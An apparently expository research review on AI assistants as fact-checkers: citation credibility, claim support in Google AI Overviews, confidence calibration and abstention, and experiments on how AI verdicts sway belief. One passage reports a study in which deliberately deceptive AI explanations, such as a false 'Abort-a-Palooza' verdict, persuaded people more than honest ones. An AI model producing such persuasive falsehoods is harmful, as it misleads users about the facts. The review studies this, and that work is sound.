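
| Assistant | Citations to credible sites | Citations to low-credibility sites | Chats with a disinformation source | Statements the cited pages support |
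|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT with GPT-4o | 75% | 2.3% | 14% | 83% |
| ChatGPT with GPT-5 | 71% | 2.0% | 15% | 85% |
| Perplexity | 86% | 0.7% | 3.5% | 86% |
| Qwen Chat | 80% | 1.1% | 4% | 74% |

Most of the remaining citations went to sites of mixed reliability. Low-credibility sites made up only 2% of GPT-5's citations, but one in seven of its chats contained a disinformation source because it cited about 20 sources per chat, compared with six for Perplexity. A longer list of sources gives readers more to check and more chances to land on a bad page, which is a drawback for a design that consists mostly of links.

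Low-credibility sites made up 4.6% of GPT-4o's citations on the war in Ukraine, the highest share for any assistant and topic. Across all the assistants, the researchers counted about 130 disinformation sources on the war. Roughly three-quarters were Russian propaganda outlets such as News Pravda, which belongs to a network that NewsGuard has tested for its influence on chatbots. GPT-4o also cited a larger share of low-credibility sites to believers (2.7%) than to checkers (1.8%), though the margins of error overlap.

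An assistant can reasonably cite a propaganda site as the origin of a claim, rather than as evidence for it. An answer that traces the Patriot story, for example, has to cite Russia's Defence Ministry, because the story came from there. Vykopal and colleagues found that at most 1.4% of any assistant's statements drew support from low-credibility pages, which is somewhat reassuring. Qwen Chat seldom cited such pages but, unlike the other assistants, relied on them heavily when it did, with about 60% of its statements in those replies resting on one.

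NPR noticed that state-aligned sites appeared more often in Claude's replies when it failed to debunk a story than when it succeeded. The sites may have misled Claude, or little else may have been written about those stories.

### Whether the cited pages support the answer

Google's AI Overviews reach more people than any chatbot. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), of Washington University in St. Louis, checked them on a much larger scale in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*. Over 40 days in March and April 2026, they ran 55,393 trending searches and collected 7,583 overviews. They broke these into 98,020 claims and had a language model compare each claim with the full text of the cited pages.

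The cited pages did not properly support 11.0% of the claims. They did not mention 7.0%, contradicted 2.7% and conflicted with one another over 1.4%. In one contradiction, an overview said that Artemis II orbits the Moon, but the cited page said the spacecraft would loop around it without entering orbit. The average overview made 13 claims, so it contained more than one that a reader could not confirm by following the links.

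Some of the missing 7% may have support on social media pages, which the researchers left out. YouTube, Facebook and Instagram are among the sites that Google's overviews cite most. Two people who rechecked 100 of the language model's decisions found none that were too harsh and two that were too lenient. Google told NPR that overviews sometimes draw on several pages and on extra background searches. That could explain how an unsupported claim came to be true, but a reader who clicks on the citation still won't find support for it there.

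Few of these claims were about wars or elections. Sports and entertainment accounted for more than half of the overviews and politics for 2%. Google showed an overview for only 7.5% of political searches, compared with 13.7% of all searches, in keeping with its stated caution on sensitive subjects. Yet overviews appeared for 27 of NPR's 30 political questions. The difference is probably due in large part to NPR phrasing its searches as questions. Xu and colleagues got an overview for 65% of searches phrased that way and 10% of the rest. Someone who wants to know whether a story is disinformation is likely to search with a question too.

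Google was better at choosing sources than at reporting them faithfully. On a credibility scale from 0 to 1, the sites cited in its overviews averaged 0.73, compared with 0.61 for those on the first page of ordinary results. Nearly 30% of the cited sites did not appear on that first page. But the credibility of the sources was only weakly related to how faithfully the overview reported them, so restricting an assistant to reputable outlets would not by itself stop it from misreporting them.

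Many statements in AI answers have no citation that readers can check. In *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), researchers split Google's AI overviews on medical questions into 24,060 statements and could score only 12,175 against a cited page. For the rest, either Google had attached no citation or the researchers could not retrieve a page they needed. One woman received an overview with advice to keep a child awake, but none of the cited pages gave that advice.

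Grok's replies contain even less to check. Wack and Warren found that only 30% named a source or gave a link, while 60% referred vaguely to reports or searches and 10% offered a verdict with no evidence. If X removed only the verdicts, most of the replies would contain almost no information. A version of Grok that only showed where claims come from would therefore have to do research that the current one either doesn't do or doesn't show.

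Even an accurate citation can mislead, because these checks test whether a statement matches a page, not whether the page is right. Meta AI's reply about Ukrainian soldiers attributed the story to Le Point, as many pro-Russian websites did. If it had cited one of those websites, a checker would have marked the attribution as supported, but the reader would still have believed that a respected French magazine had investigated the story.

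## Does an AI's stated confidence match its accuracy?

An assistant's mistakes do less harm if it sounds unsure when it makes them. But in one recent test, four models' stated confidence differed from their accuracy by 16 to 27 percentage points on average, and was little help in telling their right answers from their wrong ones. Some newer models are much better at declining questions they can't answer. Most of this evidence comes from trivia questions with settled answers, though, so it is a weaker guide to how an assistant would handle claims about a strike that happened last night.

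### Measuring confidence

Suppose an assistant gives verdicts on 100 claims, says every time that it is 95% confident, and gets 80 right. The *Brier score* is the mean squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counting a right verdict as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better. Each right verdict contributes (1 − 0.95)² = 0.0025 and each wrong one 0.95² = 0.9025, for a mean of 0.1825. If the assistant had said 80% every time, it would have scored 0.16.

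Exaggerating confidence never improves the expected score on this measure. If a verdict has a chance *q* of being right and the assistant states a confidence of *p*, its expected score is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which simplifies to (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). Only the first term depends on *p*, and it is smallest when *p* equals *q*. In the example, that term is 0.15² = 0.0225, which is the whole difference between the two scores. Statisticians call a measure with this property a strictly proper scoring rule.

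*Expected calibration error* compares confidence with accuracy more directly. Researchers sort the verdicts into bands by stated confidence and find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band. They then average the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more verdicts. The assistant that always says 95% has a calibration error of 0.15. If it always said 80%, its error would be 0, but readers still couldn't tell which 20 verdicts to doubt.

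A better assistant would distinguish easy claims from hard ones. For example, if it were right on 57 of 60 easy claims and 23 of 40 hard ones, it would state 95% confidence in each easy claim and 57.5% in each hard one.

| Stated confidence | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| 95% on every claim | 0.1825 | 0.15 |
| 80% on every claim | 0.16 | 0 |
| 95% on 60 claims, 57.5% on 40 | 0.126 | 0 |

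An AI gets a better Brier score if it is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones, but calibration error doesn't measure this. Researchers also measure it separately, as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 50% is no better than tossing a coin.

### Answering only some claims

The same assistant could use *selective answering*, judging only the 60 easy claims and abstaining on the other 40. It would then give 3 wrong verdicts instead of 20, but 40 readers would get no verdict. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to Chow, who in 1970 derived the best rule for trading off errors against abstentions.

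Of those 40 readers, 17 avoid a wrong verdict and 23 miss a right one. Abstaining is therefore worthwhile only if a wrong verdict does at least 1.35 times as much harm as a right one does good. That may well be true of a false accusation of a war crime, but probably not of a claim about a politician's voting record.

A selective assistant needs one score for its *coverage*, the share of claims it answers (60% here), and another for its accuracy on those claims (95%). Accuracy alone is easy to inflate, since an assistant could score 100% by answering a single easy claim.

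### How well models judge themselves

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested four models on 1,000 difficult four-option trivia questions, such as who received a particular engineering award in 2010. After a model answered, they showed it its answer and asked how likely the answer was to be right, on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain".

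They also recorded the probability the model gave its chosen option as it answered, a figure users don't normally see. They rescaled these probabilities using a separate set of questions. In the table, "separation" is the chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one.

| Model | Calibration error, stated confidence | Calibration error, rescaled probability | Separation, stated confidence | Separation, rescaled probability |
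|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.27 | 0.04 | 55% | 75% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.24 | 0.03 | 53% | 63% |
| Qwen 80B | 0.19 | 0.08 | 60% | 70% |
| DeepSeek 671B | 0.16 | 0.11 | 56% | 68% |

The lower errors, 0.03 to 0.11, are for the hidden signal. Kumaran and colleagues also corrected the stated confidence, which reduced its error to about 0.03 or less but did little to make it more useful. The correction replaces each rating with the model's accuracy on other questions it gave the same rating. GPT-4o was right 64% of the time, and its ratings were only slightly higher when it was right, so most corrected ratings would be near 64%, much like those of the assistant that says 80% about everything.

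When allowed to decline questions, GPT-4o declined 57% of them. Every question had a correct option, although the prompt warned that some might not. Compared with answering everything, GPT-4o gave 229 fewer wrong answers and 337 fewer right ones. Declining the same number of questions at random would have avoided about 205 wrong answers and lost about 361 right ones, so its choices of which questions to decline were only a little better than chance.

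When a model abstains because its confidence is low, its abstentions can only be as reliable as that confidence. Kumaran and colleagues directly strengthened or weakened the internal activity associated with confidence in Gemma. The model abstained on 7% of questions at the most confident setting and 67% at the least confident, but its accuracy on the questions it answered changed by less than six percentage points.

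These models are no longer current. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) tests newer ones on factual questions in fields such as law, health and business. Claude Fable 5.2 answered 79% correctly and had a net score of 67, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. It was therefore wrong on about 12% and gave a partial answer or none on the other 9%. Two of Google's Gemini 4 models were more cautious. Of the questions they didn't answer correctly, they got only 4% wrong and declined or partly answered the rest. That is a large improvement in admitting ignorance, but the measure doesn't penalise a model for withholding answers it could have got right. A model that declined every question would score a perfect 0%, and LFM3-1.7B, a far smaller model, scored 8%.

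### Telling a model when to abstain

A developer who wants fewer wrong verdicts might tell the assistant to answer only when it is at least 90% sure. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested such instructions on 12 versions of four small open models. With a stated threshold of 75%, the models abstained on 20% of questions. Adding a line that allowed only an answer or the words "I abstain" raised this to 91%. With that line included, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% made almost no difference, so abstention depended mainly on the instruction's wording rather than the stated threshold.

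Larger models respond more to the threshold but don't follow it reliably. Moon describes an experiment by Kalai and colleagues in which four leading models abstained more as the threshold rose. But at thresholds of 75% and 90%, all four scored worse under the rule in their instructions than if they had declined every question.

Better instructions help somewhat. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) compared ways of prompting GPT-5 mini on questions about obscure facts. Whenever the model answered "I don't know", they made it guess, which showed the answer it had withheld.

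| Instruction to GPT-5 mini | Questions answered | Answers that were wrong | Right answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just answer | 97% | 53% | 1% |
| Say "I don't know" if uncertain | 29% | 22% | 53% |
| State confidence, weigh stated rewards and follow principles of honesty | 56% | 36% | 19% |

A right answer earned one point, a wrong answer lost one, and "I don't know" earned 0.4. None of these prompts is best for every purpose. The simple permission to say "I don't know" produced the fewest wrong answers, but it also eliminated more than half the right ones. The same permission made Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, answer only 0.2% of the questions.

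### From trivia to disputed events

*Calibrated Selective Fact-Checking via Evidence Chain Evaluation* (Yang, July 2026) tested abstention on claims instead of quiz questions. The 95 claims covered subjects such as history, medicine and common misconceptions. GPT-5.4 could search the web and scholarly papers, run code and answer "uncertain". It abstained on 6 claims and got 87 of the other 89 right (97.8%).

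The same model with only web search, and no option to abstain, got 93 of the 95 right. Each version made two mistakes, so abstaining left six claims without a verdict and did not reduce the number of errors. The simpler version judged at least four of those six correctly. It also had a better Brier score (0.021 against 0.039), although most of the difference is because Yang scored each "uncertain" as a probability of 50%. GPT-5.4 got 96.8% right even without any tools. With so few errors to prevent, the test could hardly have shown much benefit from abstention.

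Models also seem to have trouble stating their confidence accurately when they check facts. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) reports that, on three fact-checking datasets, a measure combining a model's internal certainty with the consistency of its reasoning was better calibrated than the confidence the model stated.

Corrections to a model's stated confidence may not carry over from one kind of question to another. Moon used one set of trivia questions to correct the models' confidence, then used the corrected confidence to decide, outside the model, which answers to give on another set. At a threshold of 75%, this worked less well than giving the models the option to answer "I abstain". If a correction doesn't transfer between two sets of trivia questions, a developer has little reason to trust it on claims about a war.

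False premises are another difficulty. *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (Abbasli, Wang and Toyoda, 2026) splits replies into separate claims and gives each its own confidence. This would suit a reply such as Gemini's on the Kyiv monastery, where some points had much better support than others. For GPT-4o, the method had a calibration error of 0.006 on trivia but 0.412 on questions built around misconceptions and false premises. The gap is partly due to how confidence was measured, because the trivia score used agreement between repeated answers and the other used the model's rating of its own claims. A simpler correction had errors of about 0.1 on both sets. Still, propaganda aims to create misconceptions, and a model that has learned one will tend to be confident about it.

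An assistant that searches the web may also find sources that contradict each other. In *NOVA*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave small open models one passage with the right answer and two that supported a wrong one. The models' calibration became much worse, but their average confidence stayed about the same. Irrelevant passages made them more confident. Training the models to judge how useful each passage was improved their calibration. When passages conflict, however, the trained models are supposed to fall back on what they learned in training, which doesn't include later events.

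Srey, Lucas and colleagues (2026) found in *Truth in Contrast* that models separate true statements from false ones poorly in languages with little training text, which makes even well-calibrated confidence less useful.

An AI assistant's stated confidence is generally a poor guide to its accuracy, and this is probably also true for disputed events, where conflicting sources and false premises are common. However, the size of the error measured elsewhere does not carry over to such events, and researchers have not yet measured it for current assistants on fresh news. DeVerna and colleagues warn that their results on PolitiFact's archive may overstate performance on breaking news, since most of the claims were old.

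### When there is no agreed answer

To measure calibration, researchers need a correct answer to compare with the assistant's stated confidence, and fact-checkers often disagree about what that answer is. Suppose seven out of ten rate a post "false" and three rate it "misleading". If researchers treat the majority label as the truth, an assistant scores best by saying it is nearly 100% sure of "false", even though a fact-checker picked at random has a 30% chance of disagreeing.

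Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, demonstrate this with simulated data in which labellers split 70 to 30 on some examples. A standard correction cut the calibration error against the majority label from 3.3% to 1.1%, but raised it against individual people's labels from 6.3% to 9.6%. They recommend calibrating to the full spread of opinion. Their real data include blurry photographs and pairs of sentences that people can reasonably interpret differently.

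This works for fact-checking when people disagree about the label, such as whether a technically accurate statistic is "misleading", but not when they disagree about what happened. If seven fact-checkers blamed a Russian drone for the monastery fire and three blamed a Patriot missile, it would not follow that there was a 70% chance it was a drone, because the three might not have seen the wreckage.

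Some claims can be checked only long after an assistant has rated them. Suppose an assistant said in April that there was a 60% chance that over-reliance on AI contributed to the Minab strike. Nobody can check that estimate against the Pentagon's findings until the Pentagon publishes them. Even then, the finding would not show whether 60% was reasonable, because either outcome is compatible with it. Only a large set of such estimates can show whether claims rated 60% are true about 60% of the time. That set would also be skewed, because governments choose which findings to release.

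Calibration is even harder for claims about intent. If an assistant is 98% sure that the Patriot story is false, and 60% sure that the officials behind it knew so, assuming it is false, it should be only about 59% confident that they were spreading disinformation (0.98 × 0.60). Researchers can eventually check whether the story is false, but they may never find out what the officials knew. The cases where intent is known usually involve a forgery, a leak or a confession, so an assistant calibrated on them would probably be too quick to see deceit elsewhere.

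### "60% likely false" and "the evidence conflicts"

Suppose an anonymous account reports an explosion that nobody else has mentioned. An assistant might say the report is 60% likely to be false, just because similar reports often are. A single photograph could settle the matter within minutes, so the reader should wait. Now suppose two careful investigations of an older explosion reach opposite conclusions, and the assistant, slightly preferring one, again says 60%. Waiting may not help here, and the reader would learn more from seeing where the investigations differ. If the assistant gives only the percentage, it leaves out the most useful part of the answer, which is whether to wait or to compare the evidence.

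A conclusion can be fairly certain even when the evidence conflicts. Moscow's statement about the monastery conflicts with the wreckage, but the wreckage is far stronger evidence. An assistant that said only "the evidence conflicts" would make a well-supported conclusion sound like a toss-up. Assistants should say how likely the claim is, how much evidence there is and whether the good evidence conflicts.

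Some automated fact-checkers have a separate verdict for inconclusive evidence. *MiniVer-V* (2026) notes that FEVER and AVeriTeC, two standard sets of test claims, include such a category, but that most systems cannot predict it reliably and choose true or false anyway. Its own method for short videos adds evidence until there is enough for a verdict, and answers "insufficient" if the evidence runs out first. DeVerna and colleagues excluded answers of "not enough information" from their accuracy scores because they could not compare those answers with PolitiFact's ratings.

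Hedged wording is a weaker substitute. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) describes an attempt to help people spot wrong answers by rewording a model's least confident answers to sound unsure. This didn't help, because the models' confidence often didn't indicate which answers were wrong.

### The confidence a source list implies

A provenance-only answer states no probability, so it can't be overconfident in the usual sense. But its choice of sources, their order and their number still suggest how likely the claim is. Here are two made-up answers to the question of who damaged the Kyiv monastery:

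- "Russia's Defence Ministry blamed a Patriot missile. Dozens of Telegram channels carried similar reports. Ukraine's Security Service blamed a Russian drone."
- "Investigators found fragments of a Russian drone where it struck. Eyewitnesses confirmed a direct hit. Russia denied responsibility."

Both are accurate, and neither gives a verdict. Someone who read only the first could easily conclude that the Patriot story was more likely true than not, while someone who read only the second would probably dismiss it. The number of sources is especially misleading because repeating a story adds no new witnesses, even when dozens of channels do it, and ten newspapers describing the same drone fragments are all reporting on one investigation.

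Readers also differ in which sources they trust. DeVerna and colleagues found that OpenAI's search models mostly cited outlets with high reliability ratings and left-leaning audiences. They could not tell whether this was due to the models, the search system or the supply of reliable sources. Readers who trust those outlets and readers who don't will infer different probabilities for a claim from the same list of citations.

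Nobody can calculate a Brier score for either answer about the monastery, because neither contains a probability to compare with the outcome. If a source list leads thousands of people to the wrong conclusion, its designer can say that the list contained no conclusion. Researchers could ask readers how likely the claim is to be true and score their replies, but the scores would also reflect what readers believed before they saw the list.

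There is still a reasonable case for leaving the number out. Readers may take "95%" from a badly calibrated assistant more seriously than a list of links, and if the truth never comes out, nobody can score the number. This argument is fairly strong for claims about motive, but much weaker for claims that investigators settle within days or weeks, such as whether Le Point published a video, because a developer can check hundreds of stated probabilities on such claims and correct an assistant whose stated confidence exceeds its accuracy.

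## What does an AI verdict do to people's beliefs?

People tend to move towards an AI's verdict whether it is right or wrong. The first large warning came from *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2024). In the study, 2,159 Americans saw 40 real headlines about US politics, half of them true. About half said whether they believed each headline, and the rest said whether they would share it.

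Within each half, a control group saw only the headlines. A second group also saw ChatGPT's assessment of each one, a third could click to reveal it, and a fourth saw fact-checks that a researcher had written. DeVerna and colleagues measured discernment as the share of true headlines people believed minus the share of false ones. They had registered their plan in advance and expected ChatGPT to affect discernment.

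| What participants saw | Change in discernment from control (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's assessment | −4.5 | −10.0 to +0.9 |
| ChatGPT's assessment on request | −0.3 | −5.5 to +5.0 |
| Human fact-check | +18.1 | +12.0 to +24.0 |

ChatGPT had no reliable effect overall, and the results for sharing were similar. It called 18 of the 20 false headlines false and said it was unsure about the other two. But it called only 3 of the 20 true headlines true, called 4 false and said it was unsure about 13. Belief in the four true headlines it called false fell by 12.8 points. Belief in the two false headlines it was unsure about rose by 9.1 points, although a result from two headlines may depend heavily on those particular stories.

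The model was the March 2023 version of ChatGPT 3.5, without web search. It judged 52% of the headlines correctly if "unsure" counts as wrong, as in *Beyond AI advice* (2026), a reanalysis of the data. The human fact-checks were all correct and opened with a plain "true" or "false". Participants didn't know whether a person or a machine had written them, so the 18-point gain is evidence that clear, accurate fact-checks help, not that people prefer human ones.

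### When the chatbot is usually right

*On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) tested a much better fact-checker. In two experiments, 705 Americans rated their trust in eight recent political headlines on a five-point scale, discussed each one with a chatbot and rated it again. The chatbot used GPT-5.1 with web search and began by calling the headline "True", "False" or "Unverifiable". Its left-leaning and right-leaning versions were correct on 80% to 91% of headlines.

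| Chatbot's verdict | Change in trust, true headlines | Change in trust, false headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | +0.93 and +1.09 | −0.78 and −0.85 |
| Wrong | −0.96 and −1.02 | +0.45 and +0.27 |
| "Unverifiable" | −0.63 and +0.19 | −0.49 and −0.66 |

The two numbers in each cell are the averages from the two experiments. Nobody rated the headlines twice without using a chatbot, so some of the change could come from rating them again. But that wouldn't explain why trust in true headlines rose after correct verdicts and fell by about as much after wrong ones.

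These results conflict less with the 2023 experiment than they seem to. The older ChatGPT seldom confirmed that a true headline was true, so it had little chance to raise people's trust in one. He and colleagues also point to two other differences: their headlines were more recent, and their participants had a live conversation with the AI instead of seeing screenshots of ChatGPT's output. In the survey experiment by Renault, Mosleh and Rand, fact-checks from Grok and Perplexity made beliefs more accurate, which also suggests that a reasonably good AI analyst helps on average.

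*Beyond Detection* (Han, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when an AI's verdict is wrong. The researchers built ED2D, a system in which two teams of AI agents argue over whether a claim is true, using evidence from Wikipedia, and a panel of AI judges picks a winner. They then recruited 200 people to judge claims from Snopes, an American fact-checking site. They gave half the participants claims that ED2D had judged correctly and the other half claims it had judged wrongly. Within each half, groups of 25 saw the claim alone, with ED2D's verdict and debate, with Snopes' explanation, or with both.

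| Claims | Claim alone | With ED2D | With Snopes | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, ED2D right | 63.6% | 80.4% | 85.6% | 88.0% |
| True, ED2D right | 67.4% | 81.2% | 88.8% | 92.4% |
| False, ED2D wrong | 59.6% | 42.0% | 81.2% | 68.0% |
| True, ED2D wrong | 68.8% | 52.0% | 82.8% | 75.6% |

The percentages are the share of claims that participants judged correctly. A wrong verdict lowered their accuracy by about 17 points, slightly more than a right one raised it. On false claims, people who saw both the AI's explanation and the one from Snopes did 13 points worse than people who saw only Snopes, so a correct explanation on the same page only partly offset the AI's mistake. These errors occurred even though the researchers had warned everyone that some explanations might be AI-generated and unreliable, and paid bonuses for correct answers. A line under a chat window saying that AI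 can make mistakes is unlikely to prevent such errors any better.

Right verdicts can still outweigh wrong ones. ED2D was correct on 78% of the 448 Snopes claims in the full collection. If readers always responded as they did in the experiment, its verdicts would raise their accuracy by about 8 points on average. An analyst that was right 65% of the time, roughly the estimate for Grok's bot on X in 2025, would raise it by about 4 points, and one that was right 53% of the time would make no difference. These figures are rough because each group had only 25 people. They are also averages, and the people who received wrong verdicts ended up less accurate than if they had asked nobody.

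### Trust and prior beliefs

How much a verdict changes someone's mind also depends on what they think of its source. In *When an AI Says It Is False*, Liao, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 291 Americans simulated social media posts with fact-checks attributed to either an AI or a human. Each fact-check cited contradicting evidence, pointed to suspicious wording, or gave no explanation.

Participants trusted AI and human fact-checkers about equally, according to Penn State's *Users trust AI and human fact-checkers equally, but for different reasons*. They thought of AI as objective and precise, which raised their trust, but also as lacking human judgement, which lowered it. They were more likely to think it lacked human judgement when the fact-checker cited evidence, even though they understood those verdicts better than the ones about wording. Apparently they saw weighing evidence as a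 job for a person. They preferred some explanation to none. But these results are about trust, which helps people only if it rises and falls with the fact-checker's accuracy.

The effect of a verdict also depends on what people already believe about the subject. Amaddio, Goebel and colleagues ran two studies with 1,372 people in 2023 (*Prior beliefs & automated fact checking*, 2026). Everyone read a false claim that falling gun ownership had brought violent crime in Kentucky to a 50-year low. They then read a correction from a supposed AI fact-checker saying that gun ownership had not changed. Supporters of gun control were more likely to keep believing the claim.

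In the first study, participants guessed that such a system would be about 70% accurate on average, but individual guesses ranged from 0% to 100%. In the second, the researchers told some people that the system was 67% accurate and others that it was 97% accurate. Those told 97% believed the false claim less, by half a point on a seven-point scale, and their belief depended less on their views on guns. Each additional point of support for gun control, also on a seven-point scale, was associated with 0.43 points more belief in the claim among people told 67% and 0.28 points more among those told 97%.

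This looks like political bias, but someone with no political motive would show a similar pattern. Suppose one reader thinks a claim is 50% likely to be true and another thinks it is 90% likely. An analyst, equally accurate on true and false claims, calls it false. By Bayes' rule, which combines a prior belief with new evidence, their beliefs should change as follows:

| Belief before the verdict | After "false" from a 67% accurate analyst | After "false" from a 97% accurate analyst |
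|---|---|---|
| 50% | 33% | 3% |
| 90% | 82% | 22% |

The two readers end up 49 points apart with the first analyst but only 19 apart with the second. Amaddio and colleagues mention this explanation and also found that people rated the system as less reliable when it contradicted their views. Their data can't separate motive from reasonable doubt. The studies also had no group that saw the false claim without a correction, so they don't measure how much the corrections helped overall.

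Prior beliefs can also protect people from an assistant's mistakes. Someone with good reason to believe that a strike hit the Minab school is less likely to believe a chatbot that wrongly calls the strike a hoax. A high accuracy figure makes a verdict more persuasive, so a company that exaggerates its assistant's accuracy also makes the assistant's mistakes more persuasive.

Evidence is mixed on whether AI fact-checks affect liberals and conservatives differently. University of Colorado Boulder's *AI fact‑checking works, but mostly for progressives* (2026) describes two experiments with 370 people in which AI fact-checks reduced belief in false news more than human ones did, mainly among progressives. A study by He and colleagues, which used newer chatbots and live conversations, found only small differences between liberals and conservatives.

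### Why people accept wrong verdicts

People can mistake a fluent explanation for proof. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI systems* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 1,192 people saw headlines or trivia with an AI verdict, either alone or with a reason. False verdicts with reasons changed people's beliefs more than false verdicts alone, and even more than honest verdicts with reasons. One false headline said that Planned Parenthood, an American reproductive health organisation, had announced an "Abort-a-Palooza". The AI called it true because the organisation was planning a nationwide bus tour for an abortion campaign. Even if the tour was real, it wouldn't show that anyone had announced the event, but the detail is specific and sounds relevant.

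Scoring well on a test of careful thinking did not reliably protect people. But participants found explanations less credible when the reason didn't support the conclusion. Readers can spot that flaw from the text alone, while they need outside knowledge to spot a false reason. The researchers used only the better explanations from their model, GPT-3. An unfiltered set might have been less persuasive, but current models write much more convincingly than GPT-3 did.

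Explanations can also discourage checking. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) links AI-written explanations to people being worse at detecting the AI's errors and more likely to accept its answers. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) studied 208 people evaluating an AI fact-checker. The participants consulted the underlying documents less often when the AI explained its verdict in words, but they went back to the documents when the explanation seemed inadequate.

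People who ask about breaking news usually don't know enough to challenge a wrong answer. In the ED2D experiment, wrong explanations did somewhat more damage on current events than on settled facts. Most people asking who hit the Kyiv monastery can't recognise parts of a Russian drone, so if an assistant invents a detail about the wreckage, they have nothing to compare it with.

The effect of an "unsure" answer is harder to predict. It increased belief in two false headlines in the 2023 experiment, but "Unverifiable" reduced trust in false headlines in both 2026 experiments. The wording may partly explain the difference. The older ChatGPT often wrote something like "It is possible that" a story was true, but added that it had no information about it. A reader who half believes the story could take that as partial support, while the single word "Unverifiable" sounds more like a warning. Nobody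 has tested this explanation by varying only the wording.

An assistant that declines to judge a claim can therefore still change what readers believe. If it says it can't tell whether AI caused the strike on the school in Minab, some readers may infer that AI did, and others may start to doubt that the strike happened. It would be safer for the assistant to say first that a strike hit the school, and then that it can't tell whether AI caused it.

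### A month with a chatbot

An assistant that gives people correct beliefs could still leave them worse at judging news on their own. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026) followed 67 people for four weeks, with sessions at the start, after two weeks and at the end. In each session, participants judged four headline-image pairs, two real and two AI-generated. They then discussed each pair with a chatbot built on GPT-4o, which tried to persuade them of the right answer, and judged the pair again. Finally, they judged new pairs without help.

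The chatbot raised participants' accuracy by an average of 21.3 percentage points. The researchers had first removed every item the chatbot got wrong, so this result shows the effect of an AI that makes no mistakes. Participants who started out wrong changed their minds in 81% of conversations.

When participants judged new items without help after the conversations, their accuracy was 15.3 points lower in week 4 than at the start. Almost all of the decline was on fake news, and accuracy on real news stayed about the same. Participants also agreed with the chatbot more often over the weeks. Eighteen of the 67 were sceptical of the AI at first but gradually gained confidence in it, and some said it had taught them to spot false information, although the group as a whole had not improved.

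Rani and colleagues acknowledge that the study had no control group of people who judged news for a month without AI. The decline could therefore be due to the chatbot, boredom or harder fakes in the later sessions. The judgements people made at the start of each session, before they used the chatbot that day, are a partial check. Accuracy on those fell by 6.8 points, with a confidence interval from a fall of 15.3 points to a rise of 1.7.

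The fall after the conversations was 8.5 points larger than the fall before them. A rough calculation that treats the two falls as independent gives a margin of error of about 12 points on that difference, so the difference could easily be due to chance. With 67 people and no control group, the study can't establish that the chatbot damaged anyone's skills, but it does count against the hope that people gain much skill just by being talked out of their mistakes.

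Han and colleagues did have a control group, and they found a benefit instead. People who had just seen correct ED2D verdicts got 75.9% of new claims right without help, compared with 66.9% in the control group. But they took this test straight after a single session, and each group had only 25 people judging ten claims each. Some of the published percentages are also impossible for 25 people judging five claims of each kind, unless answers were missing. Verdicts could have both an immediate benefit and a gradual loss, but neither result is strong.

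The style of the conversation may matter. In MIT Media Lab's *Does using AI help us learn or just get quick answers?*, people did worse on their own when the chatbot had given the answer immediately and better when it had asked guiding questions. The researchers didn't assign these styles at random, and they examined 21 of them, so about one would look significant by chance. The idea deserves a randomized trial, because an assistant could easily ask what makes a photograph suspicious before giving its own verdict.

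### Human errors and unopened links

People also believe professional fact-checkers when they make mistakes. Earlier studies cited by He and colleagues found that wrong warning labels reduced trust in accurate news. The human fact-checks in the 2023 experiment contained no errors, so it compared a flawed AI with an ideal human. Professionals often disagree, so some of their verdicts must be wrong. A fairer experiment would show people human verdicts with as many errors as professionals make.

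AI mistakes may still be harder to correct than human ones. A fact-checking organisation publishes its verdict where critics can find it, and can add a correction to the same page. A chatbot may repeat the same error in thousands of private conversations, and the people who read it may never learn that it was wrong.

The best argument for giving a verdict is that many readers will never look at anything else. Warren and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people clicked on any of the sources in an AI's answer only 22% to 28% of the time. When participants in the 2023 experiment had to press a button to see ChatGPT's assessment, about half pressed it for most headlines and the other half for only a few. Someone who reads only the first line of an answer learns more from "No, a Russian drone hit the cathedral" than from three links.

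## Do people judge better from evidence alone?

Good evidence without a verdict makes people noticeably better at telling true claims from false ones. In the few direct tests, it helped about as much as a verdict from an AI that is right 70% to 75% of the time. When the AI was wrong, the evidence misled people less than the verdict did. But evidence takes longer to read than a verdict, many people never open it, and weak evidence can make their judgments worse than having no evidence.

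### Passages or a verdict

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) made the cleanest comparison in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*. They asked 80 people to judge 20 claims each, half of them true. Other people had written the claims, based on Wikipedia articles, to fool readers. One true claim was that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons.

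The researchers divided the participants into five groups of 16. One group saw only the claims. A second also got the ten Wikipedia paragraphs that a search system ranked most relevant. A third got a short explanation in which ChatGPT used the same paragraphs to judge whether the claim was true. A fourth got two ChatGPT explanations, one for the claim and one against it. The fifth got both the paragraphs and the explanation given to the third group.

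People judged 59% of claims correctly without help, 73% with the passages and 74% with ChatGPT's verdict. They took 2.53 minutes per claim with the passages and 1.01 minutes with the verdict. At those rates, in ten minutes a person would judge about four claims with the passages and get three right, or about ten with the verdicts and get seven right.

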